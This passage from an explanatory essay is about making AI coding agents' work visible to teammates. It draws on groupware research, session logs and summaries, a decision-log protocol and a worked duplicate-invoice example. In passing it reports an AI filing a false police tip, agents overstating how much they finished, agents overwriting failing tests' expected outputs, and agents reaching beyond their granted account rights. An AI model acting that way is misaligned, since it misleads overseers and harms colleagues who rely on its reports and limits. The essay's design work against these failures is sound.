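The Canmore administrators had a complete record of the change, because the gate was on the plan in front of them. Anthropic had the log of Claude's false police tip for 72 days before anyone found the tip. A record can later make people aware of what happened, but only if they look at it or software brings it to their attention.

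Tam and Greenberg describe how checking for changes took too much effort in TeamWave Workplace, a commercial program in which people shared documents in virtual rooms. Users had to log in, go to a room and look around. They visited too rarely and missed changes when they did visit, so they became reluctant to leave urgent information there and set up workarounds by email. A page of agent sessions could fail in the same way if teammates have to remember to open it.

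Agent logs can also be very large. In October 2025, Willison had 379 MB of Claude Code logs on one machine. That is roughly the size of 600 novels of 100,000 words each, at about 0.6 MB of plain text per novel, although formatting and tool output probably account for much of it. GitHub trims the request or response in a streamed record that would otherwise exceed 1 MB, so a log that a company keeps for audits can be incomplete.

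PastDraw had a small version of this problem. It could replay every change to a drawing, but viewers had to watch the whole sequence, including trivial edits. Tam and Greenberg call this "too much of a good thing" and suggest letting people skim and slow down for the interesting parts.

The display probably affects a good deal how well people find errors and reasons in logs. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, people found an agent's errors more accurately with a diagram of its run than with ordinary logs. But in Oota and colleagues' study, two people who judged the same complete records often disagreed about whether the agent had followed its plan. People therefore have trouble interpreting a log as well as finding the relevant part of it.

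Exarhakos and colleagues built EvoGraph, a tool that automatically saves prompts together with the code changes they produced and shows them as points on a branching graph. A developer can go back to any point, compare two of them or trace a piece of code to the prompt behind it. Twenty people did one programming task with EvoGraph and another with an ordinary AI assistant. They reported that EvoGraph made AI-generated changes easier to track and took less mental effort. However, they were judging work they had just done themselves, which is easier to follow than a teammate's history from six months earlier.

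### Searching and summarising the logs

Searching a log works well when a person knows what to look for. The exports colleague can search for the name of the export file and skip everything else. But search can't answer the question Tam and Greenberg put first, because someone who doesn't know the exports have changed has no reason to search for them.

A summary can show people changes they didn't know to look for. GitHub's *Gain insights across your agent sessions with /chronicle* (2026) presents a command that turns a developer's session history into a standup summary, like the updates team members give in short daily meetings. GitHub says the version in Copilot's command-line tool covers the last 24 hours by default and groups the work by completion status.

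A summary of an agent's work risks overstating what the agent completed. In Yang and colleagues' study of disputed reports, most of the false claims overstated how much the agent had achieved. The study did not test Copilot's summaries, which might be more accurate because they draw on the session history. But much of that history consists of the agent's own messages, and the stored copy may be incomplete. In June 2026, VS Code's *Query session history with chronicle* listed limits of 1,000 characters for each user message and 5,000 for each response. If an agent reported at the end of a long reply that two tests still failed, the stored copy could omit that statement.

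The best format is probably a short summary with each claim linked to the step in the log that supports it. "Updated the date format in exports" would link to the edit, and "all tests pass" to the test run. Readers could then check the claims that matter to them without reading the rest of the log. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* describes something similar, a tool that brings in the logs of the cloud agent's work on a pull request so that people can ask what the agent changed, what it checked and why. The answers are still a model's interpretation of the log, so they need links too.

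Most of these tools help the initiator more than they help teammates. GitHub lets people query only the sessions they started, and sharing a session doesn't make it appear in anyone else's search results. Ines can ask what her agents did last week, but the exports colleague can't ask what everyone's agents did to the export code in that time, which is what a returning teammate is most likely to want to know.

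### Whether reviewers want the history

The developers Exarhakos and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether an AI's interaction history would help them review code. One thought it might be too complicated for a reviewer to follow, and didn't care how the author had prompted the AI as long as the code worked and looked good. Others said it would help them spot possible errors, and one of them would use it to decide "which sections to look at more".

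They differ much as the newspaper editor and the graphic artist do. The first reviewer wants to see the outcome and the others also want to see the process, and each is right for some changes. A reviewer can judge a small function by reading and testing it. But if the agent overwrote the expected output of a failing test, the final code may look fine and all the tests will pass. The reviewer would see in the log that the test had failed first.

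The interviews covered only eight developers, all in their twenties and recruited through personal contacts and local computer science Slack channels, so they can't show which opinion is more common. The participants agreed more about their own work. They generally wanted to tell AI-generated edits from their own, because they needed to know what to check.

It seems sensible for a team to attach the agent's history to a pull request without requiring every reviewer to read it. A reviewer who finds something odd can then open the history at the relevant step. Requiring everyone to read full logs would take a lot of time, and reviewers would probably soon approve them as quickly as they approve permission prompts.

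### When a file stays the same but its meaning changes

A record can also mislead because nobody has updated it. Suppose a team writes in a shared file in March that all dates should put the day first. In June, they agree in a meeting that exports should start with the year, because a customer's software needs it, but nobody updates the file. Its version history correctly shows no change since March. The night of the meeting, an agent reads the file and wrongly changes the exports to put the day first.

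In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (November 2026), Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research use "coordination continuity" to mean the extent to which a team keeps a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on. Drawing on three settings, they argue that shared access to records isn't enough for this, because goals and plans can persist while their significance for the work changes.

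One small scientific team worked with large-scale biological data and kept notes, specifications and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could use. Before an analysis, an agent would ask structured questions one at a time, and the team often answered them together. In one session, three people each gave a different answer to the same question. The discussion gave everyone a clearer shared understanding, but parts of it never entered the prompt or the specification. When members later passed agent-generated code to each other, the next person could often see what the code did but not why.

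Another was a machine-learning research team, seven of whose members took part. The team worked in two-week cycles with regular meetings. Between meetings, members believed they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted it differently, and often didn't notice until the next meeting. Members reported that agents increased the amount of code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood.

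The remaining setting was the researchers' own shared repository, the Assembly, which they used from March to October 2026. Their agents looked first at the written goals and specifications, but the written goals often stayed the same while the team's thinking developed in meetings and in work with agents. The Assembly also contained transcripts of every meeting, 186 at the time of writing, so it often contained the newer thinking too. However, it was hard to tell which parts of the material an agent was using.

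Lindley and colleagues suggest that systems should help people judge the status of a record, such as whether a goal is current or historical, or whether a plan still holds or has been replaced. Status can change quickly, as when the goals for a presentation become historical soon after the meeting. It can also differ between people, since one colleague may accept a plan that another opposes. A permanent label such as "approved" could therefore mislead as much as no label.

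They would have systems ask people to check a record at what they call consequential moments, when an action depends on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect others. The date change is probably one of these moments. Before rewriting the exports, the agent could ask Ines, "The date rule is from March. Does it still apply to exports?"

Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework by applying it to new work and measuring the results. They developed it partly from these three cases, so the cases can't also confirm it. Two of the cases are small studies, the third is the researchers' own working environment, and AI helped to analyse the data.

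The problem itself is convincing and older than agents, since teams have always let documents go out of date. A human colleague, though, might have been in the June meeting or wondered why the exports looked different. An agent that starts from the file lacks that context unless someone provides it, as Team Agent's colleagues found when it quoted their stale notes.

The proposed solution is harder to judge. Lindley and colleagues name signs that a check may be worthwhile, such as an action that is difficult to reverse or a transfer of responsibility. These signs help identify risky actions but not stale records. To connect the June decision with the March file, software would have to recognise that one remark in a long transcript overrides one sentence in the file. If it can't do this reliably, it will have to ask about many records that are still valid, and people may stop considering the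 questions carefully.

### Recording decisions as well as actions

Another approach is to record decisions in a structured form when people make them. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) of the company Brightbeam AI, proposes a common format for the messages that people, agents and other software exchange about shared work. A program called the Coordinator checks each message and logs those it accepts. Participants can add entries to the log but are not supposed to alter old ones.

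In one CHAP example, an agent drafts a reply to a customer whose order arrived broken. Alice, the reviewer, makes a paragraph warmer and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit. Many systems would keep only her final text. CHAP stores her exact edits, the result, the time and her reason, that the tone was "too procedural for an eight-year customer with repeated failures". It also stores a hash of the agent's draft, which can show whether a copy is identical. Another field records whether Alice refined the agent's decision or replaced it.

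Other entries can record details that session logs and commits often leave unclear, such as who assigned a task, who accepted it, or what the next step was when one person handed work to another. An agent can also state that it should not decide something, so that people don't mistake its silence for a crash. For Ines's team, an entry could record that she approved the new format for the app's screens but rejected it for exports, along with her reason. This is close to the "why" that Tam and Greenberg expected authors to supply.

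CHAP refers to the relevant tool calls rather than copying every one, and includes hashes of their inputs and outputs where available. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a stored log is genuine, but can't use it to recover a log that Claude Code deleted after 30 days. A team that adopted CHAP would still need its session logs and would have to decide how long to keep them.

Entries can also contain the hash of the entry before them. If someone changes an old entry, a check will show that its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. These hashes are optional, as are the rules for recording reviews. The smallest version of CHAP keeps an ordered log of tasks and participants, and its users have to trust whoever runs the Coordinator.

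The reasons in the log will be useful only if people write them carefully. Shahid and colleagues recognise that structured reviews could overburden reviewers or encourage them to approve work mechanically. A busy reviewer might type "fixed wording" fifty times a day, which would meet the format's requirements without explaining the changes. CHAP also lets a participant mark an item as superseded. This would have prevented the mistake with the March date rule, but only if somebody in the June meeting had remembered to do it.

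The June 2026 version is a draft. Its developers have built two working implementations that pass the same set of tests, but they list studies of CHAP in real work as future work. They also have not resolved how a log that nobody may alter can comply with the right under European law to have personal data erased. For now, they suggest storing sensitive content outside the log and including only a reference and a hash. If someone then deletes the content, the log still shows that Alice made a decision and when, but perhaps not what she decided about.

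## Choosing displays for the missing elements, with a worked example

A team that gave every awareness element its own display would spend much of the day watching agents. Gutwin and Greenberg suggest deciding how much support an element needs by how closely people interact in the task and how often the element changes.

Closer interaction requires more specific information. Greenberg and Gutwin (1998), in *From Technically Possible to Socially Natural Groupware*, distinguish tight coupling, in which people work intensely on the same thing, from loose coupling, in which they work individually in a shared setting. Two people drawing one sketch need to see each other's pens move, while two people working at opposite ends of a large plan need to know only roughly where the other is.

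Elements of agent work that change faster need more frequent updates. The initiator usually stays the same for a whole run, the agent's status changes a few times, and which file it is reading can change every few seconds.

These tests determine how detailed and current a display should be, but not whether the information matters. A colleague may badly need to know about a job that will change their records tonight, even though the schedule changes only once. To judge whether information matters, Gutwin and Greenberg suggest looking at what people use awareness for, such as coordinating or helping each other. One practical way to do this is to ask what a particular colleague would do differently if they knew.

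### Where to put a display and what form to give it

Designers then have two choices. They can place a display in the workspace, where the information arises, or in a separate part of the interface. They can also make it literal, like a raw stream of tool calls, or symbolic, like a short label for each call. Together these choices form a two-by-two grid.

| | In the workspace | Apart from it |
|---|---|---|
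| **Literal** | People: telepointers. Agents: the floating character on the Figma canvas | People: a miniature of a colleague's screen. Agents: terminal streams, session log viewers |
| **Symbolic** | People: text coloured by author. Agents: commit trailers, claims on tickets | People: a list of who is logged in. Agents: session panels, status lists |

Some products fall into more than one box. GitHub's panel in the VS Code editor lists a developer's Copilot tasks with their status, which is symbolic, and opens the session logs, which are literal. Somebody running five tasks can see which one needs an answer, but a colleague in accounts who doesn't use Copilot won't see the panel.

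Gutwin and Greenberg prefer literal displays in the workspace. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* draws on their framework for its Figma agent, using the position of the agent's character to show what the agent is attending to.

The drawback is that people have to be looking at the right part of the workspace. This is a bigger problem with agents, because they can work overnight when nobody is watching, and a moving cursor leaves no record. Overnight work therefore needs marks that stay visible until someone arrives.

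A pull request has the opposite problem, because it lasts but appears late. Greenberg and Gutwin describe an early drawing program, XSketch, that sent a line to other people's screens only after its author had finished drawing it. Teammates are in a similar position when an agent works for an hour and then opens a pull request.

Making a display more noticeable can also make it more distracting. *Exploring Avatar-Based Representations of Desktop Analytical Workflows for Asymmetric Collaborative Visual Analytics* (2026) compared a plain cursor with two avatars, "Embodied" and "Distanced", as ways to represent a collaborator. In an easy round of the task, participants reported more awareness of the collaborator with either avatar than with the cursor. But they found the Embodied avatar more distracting than the Distanced one. In a harder round, the Embodied avatar still scored higher than the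 cursor on awareness, while scores for noticing the collaborator fell with the Distanced avatar.

### Radar views for people working together

The best evidence that awareness displays help comes from radar views, which are small maps of the whole workspace, usually in a corner of the screen. Gutwin and Greenberg built one and redesigned it twice after using it for newspaper layout. The original showed only objects moving. When they compared it with their list of elements, they concluded that some tasks needed more information about location, activity and identity. They added a shaded rectangle showing the area each person could see and a tiny pointer for each person's mouse, and later a photograph of each person.

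People also had trouble acting on what they saw in the map, so the last version let them move objects and point at things inside it. They could drag their own rectangle over a colleague's to see the colleague's work in full detail.

Gutwin and Greenberg then ran a controlled experiment, which they published as *Effects of Awareness Support on Groupware Usability* (1998) and in a longer report, *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support* (1998), which became a journal article in 1999. All three describe the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm each other.

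Twenty pairs of students built pipelines in a workspace four times as wide and four times as high as the screen. Partners could talk but could not see each other's screens. Ten pairs started with the radar view and ten with a basic map. The basic map showed only the viewer's own rectangle and updated an object's position only after someone had finished moving it. The radar view showed both people's rectangles and pointers, and showed objects as they moved.

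| Task | What the pair did | Average time, basic map | Average time, radar view | Words, basic map | Words, radar view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | One person led the other to ten places that needed welding | 4.6 min | 3.2 min | 221 | 99 |
| Copy | One person built from a picture, and the other copied each piece | 3.1 min | 3.4 min | 73 | 129 |
| Direct | One person, who could not move around, talked the other through adding six pieces | 4.4 min | 3.2 min | 281 | 224 |

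The word counts cover only words used to give directions or point out pieces. The differences in time for Follow and Direct were statistically significant, as was the difference in words for Follow. No difference in the Copy task was significant. The average time was 30% lower for Follow and 27% lower for Direct, which Gutwin and Greenberg describe as about 25%.

The recordings suggest why. In Follow, the welder could find the right place by lining up one rectangle with another, so the pair no longer needed long descriptions of which pipe was which. In Direct, the person giving instructions could see their partner start to go the wrong way. With the basic map, they often learned of the mistake only when the partner dropped a piece to show their own location.

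In the Copy task, people with the basic map could show their partner a piece by dropping it, which worked almost as well as dragging it across the radar view. Some pairs with the radar view described pieces in words when they could have shown them. One participant said she kept forgetting they could both see the same map.

After trying both versions, all 38 people who answered preferred the radar view overall. Their effort ratings after the first three tasks had not differed between the versions, perhaps because they had nothing to compare with yet. Pairs who switched from the radar view to the basic map became slower at Follow and Direct, by an average of 41 and 28 seconds, even though they had practised. Gutwin and Greenberg treat this comparison as exploratory because practice also affects the times.

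The tasks were short, and the researchers designed them so that one person had information the other needed. Real work includes long periods when a colleague's location doesn't matter, so the overall saving would be smaller. The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a display helps when people need information immediately, would struggle to put it into words, and have no other easy way to get it.

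A display also has to be easy to reach. Greenberg and Gutwin admit that at one point they did not use their own groupware because contacting a colleague and starting the program took too much effort.

### Evidence with AI partners

There is no known comparable experiment with agents. Such an experiment would give some teams a display of an agent's work, withhold it from others, and measure how well people do their own jobs alongside the agent. Yan and colleagues' test of VibeTrace, Joshi and Yeh's writing study and the Figma studies each lack at least one of these parts.

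*An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (2025) cites earlier research in which awareness of an AI's presence improved users' engagement and experience of collaborating. That is encouraging, but a better experience doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

The nearest experiment is in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to solve puzzles by text chat. A Helper could see the target pattern of four blocks, and a Worker had to choose the right blocks from 24 and arrange them. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress whenever the Worker sent a message. The other Helpers had to rely on words.

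Pairs with the shared view reproduced the pattern exactly in more cases, a clearly significant difference, but they did not use significantly fewer words. In earlier puzzle studies, human pairs who lost their shared view talked more to compensate. Without the shared view, the pairs with an AI made more mistakes but did not talk measurably more. If this holds for agents, a missing display may lead to errors instead of extra questions, and nobody would notice the problem from the chat.

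The study is only indirect evidence about teams. Each person had one AI partner and no colleagues, and in half of the pairs the AI was the Helper, so it watched the person's work. Poelitz and colleagues also used pictures that arrived with messages, not a continuous view, and a puzzle of four blocks is much simpler than a billing system. Teams therefore still have to choose displays for agents mostly by reasoning from the elements, and they should be ready to find that they chose wrong.

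### An invented example: duplicate invoices

Here is how that reasoning might go for a made-up team of four. Ines writes code. Tomas reviews changes to the repository. Ruth works in the billing system and answers customers. Joost designs the app and does not work with invoices.

1. At 17:40, Ines starts an agent in her terminal and asks it to find out why some customers have received two invoices, and to fix it.
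2. The agent queries the billing system through its API, using an account that several of the team's programs share. It reads 4,000 invoices.
3. It runs scripts in the terminal to compare them and finds 63 duplicates.
4. It edits two files so that the invoicing program will stop producing duplicates.
5. At 18:25, it opens a pull request under Ines's name, with no mark of an agent.
6. At 18:30, it schedules a re-run for 02:00 on the company's server, which will check the invoices again and cancel the duplicates. It reports this to Ines, who goes home.

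At 18:45, Ruth reads a complaint from a customer who has paid twice and refunds the second payment. At 02:00, the agent cancels the same invoice, and the billing system credits the customer again.

The table shows what each observer can find out. The rows from presence to reach cover the evening's work, from 17:40 to 18:30. The history rows cover what people can learn at nine the next morning, including about the re-run. "Yes" means the person has access to something that answers the question for the whole task. "Partly" means the answer is incomplete or misleading, and "no" means they would have to ask.

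| Element | Ines, initiator | Tomas, in the repository | Ruth, in billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes | No | No |
| Identity | Yes | Partly: only Ines's name | No |
| Authorship | Yes | Partly: Ines looks like the writer | No |
| Action | Yes | Partly: the edits, from 18:25 | No |
| Intention | Yes | Partly: the code fix, not the re-run | No |
| Artifact | Partly: scripts may affect unnamed files | Partly: the two files | No |
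| Location | Yes | Partly: the branch, from 18:25 | No |
| Gaze | Partly: not everything scripts read | No | No |
| View | Partly: not what a summary left out | No | No |
| Reach | Partly: not all the rights of the billing account | Partly: the permission file | No |
| Action history (how) | Yes | No | No |
| Artifact history | Yes | Partly: the files | Partly: the invoices |
| Event history | Yes | Partly: commit and pull request times | Partly: cancellation times |
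| Presence history | Yes | No | Partly: only the shared account's name |
| Location history | Partly: not everything scripts read | Partly: the changed files | Partly: the cancelled invoices |
| Action history (what) | Yes | Partly: the edits | Partly: the cancellations |

Ines has 11 yeses and five partlys. Tomas has no yeses, 11 partlys and five nos. Ruth has no yeses, five partlys and 11 nos. Of the 48 answers, 11 are yes, 21 are partly and 16 are no.

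Ruth knows the least about the task, although it affects her work most. In the evening she can see no sign of it because the agent has only read from the billing system. By the time she can see anything, the agent has cancelled the invoices.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If the agent had committed under its own account, with Ines as co-author, Tomas would have had better answers about identity and authorship. The count also gives every row equal weight, though some rows matter more than others.

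### Applying the tests to the gaps

Only a few of the 37 incomplete answers would change what somebody does.

| Gap | Who needs it | How closely they work with the agent | How often it changes | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices the re-run will cancel | Ruth | Very closely: both change the same invoices | Once, when the agent schedules the run | The exact invoices and the time, in advance |
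| Who wrote the code | Tomas | Closely: he reviews those lines | Not after the commit | The agent and Ines |
| Whether an agent is active, and why | Tomas and Ruth | Loosely | A few times in the evening | One line, updated at each change |
| Current file or command | Nobody except Ines | Hardly at all | Every few seconds | Nothing |
| Text it has read or still has in context | Tomas, occasionally | Loosely | Every few seconds | Nothing by default |

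Joost doesn't appear in the table because he needs nothing. Gutwin and Greenberg mention a separate model for large virtual spaces with many people, in which awareness should decrease with distance. They consider it a complement to their own framework, which assumes a small group whose members probably all want to keep track of each other. Members of a small team can also be far apart in this sense, as Joost is from the invoices.

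### Two displays

The team could close the important gaps with two displays, a run card and a mark on each affected object.

The run card is an entry in a list that the whole team can open, including people without access to the repository. It is symbolic and apart from the workspace. At 18:30, it might contain this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent and initiator | Coding agent, one session, for Ines |
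| Goal | Find and fix duplicate invoices |
| Status | Evening work finished at 18:30; next run at 02:00 |
| Done so far | Checked 4,000 invoices, edited two files, opened a pull request |
| Will change | 63 invoices |
| Account rights | Can edit the repository and cancel any open invoice |

The harness should fill in the counts and the lists of affected objects from the tool results and a file comparison, because agents tend to overstate what they have finished. After the re-run, the harness adds the time and the number of cancelled invoices. Finished runs stay in the list so people can look back at them.

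The mark is also symbolic, but it appears on the objects in the workspace. The commits show the agent's name and Ines's. Each of the 63 invoices has a note that Ines's agent will cancel it at 02:00 as a duplicate, with a link to the run card. After the run, the note shows the cancellation time and the number of the original invoice.

The warning belongs on the invoice, because Ruth has to open it to refund a customer and has no reason to check a list of agent runs first. The run card contains almost everything the marks do, so it would be enough by the count alone, but the count doesn't measure whether people would look at the information available to them.

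The note should also have a button that removes an invoice from the run, because before the radar view was redesigned, people had trouble using information from a map they could only look at. At 18:45, Ruth opens the invoice, sees the note and presses the button. She can then refund the customer without finding Ines, who has gone home.

The notes are useful only if they match what the agent does. By 02:00, the invoicing program may have produced new duplicates that nobody has marked. The harness should limit the run to invoices that still have a note, and list any new duplicates for Ruth to check in the morning. This restricts the agent slightly, but Ruth can rely on it not to touch an invoice without a note.

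With both displays in place, Tomas and Ruth have the same answers:

| Answer | Elements for Tomas and Ruth |
|---|---|
| Yes | Presence, identity, authorship, intention, artifact, artifact history, event history, presence history, action history (what) |
| Partly | Action, location, reach, location history |
| No | Gaze, view, action history (how) |

Ines also gains one yes, for the artifact, because the card lists what her agent's scripts have changed. Reach remains partial for everybody. The card shows the rights of the accounts the agent is supposed to use, and an agent may find another route. The new count looks like this:

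| Observer | Yes, before and after | Partly, before and after | No, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 11, then 12 | 5, then 4 | 0, then 0 |
| Tomas | 0, then 9 | 11, then 4 | 5, then 3 |
| Ruth | 0, then 9 | 5, then 4 | 11, then 3 |
| Total | 11, then 30 | 21, then 12 | 16, then 6 |

The team could have reached a higher total by adding a shared terminal and an agent cursor in the editor. Neither would have prevented the double refund, because Ruth doesn't look at the terminal or the editor. She might also miss the notes, especially if she handles dozens of invoices an hour. The team could easily test this by asking her, a few evenings in a row, which invoices an agent is about to change.

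### Leaving the step-by-step history closed

Tomas and Ruth still can't see how the agent carried out each operation. The session log would show them, but for two reasons the team shouldn't link it to the run card in this case, even though that would be an easy way to let everyone open it.

One is attention. If the evening's work took 140 tool calls, reporting each one to Ines's three colleagues would send 420 notifications for a task that needs one decision from one of them. A log that people open when they choose interrupts nobody, but it is still long, and a reviewer who feels obliged to read it has less time for the code. Designers working with the Figma agent mostly stopped watching it when their own task was much more important. Ruth, who has an angry customer waiting, would presumably do the same.

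The other is privacy, because the log includes Ines's messages to the agent. She might have written that she suspects her own change from October, or that Ruth's import is probably to blame. If she knows all her colleagues can read this, she may leave out a suspicion that would have helped the agent, or try it first in a private chat that leaves the team with no record. The professionals in Morris and Maes's study were also less comfortable sharing their AI conversations with larger audiences. The log also contains customers' names and payments, which Tomas may have no right to see.

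For the same reason, the harness shouldn't copy Ines's prompt into the "goal" field. She can write that line herself or approve a suggested one.

Another 1998 paper by Gutwin and Greenberg, summarised in AcaWiki's *Design for individuals, design for groups*, argues that what an individual needs from groupware often conflicts with what the group needs. In this case, opening the log would give the group more information but take away Ines's private place to think.

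Keeping the log closed also has a drawback. If the agent changed a test so that it would pass, Tomas might see that in the log but miss it in the finished code. For an ordinary code change with no customer data, attaching the log to the pull request would probably be better. Here, Tomas can ask Ines for the steps that concern a particular line, and she can remove the private parts before sharing them. The team therefore has to keep the log for as long as someone might reasonably ask, which for invoices could be much longer than Claude Code's default of 30 days.
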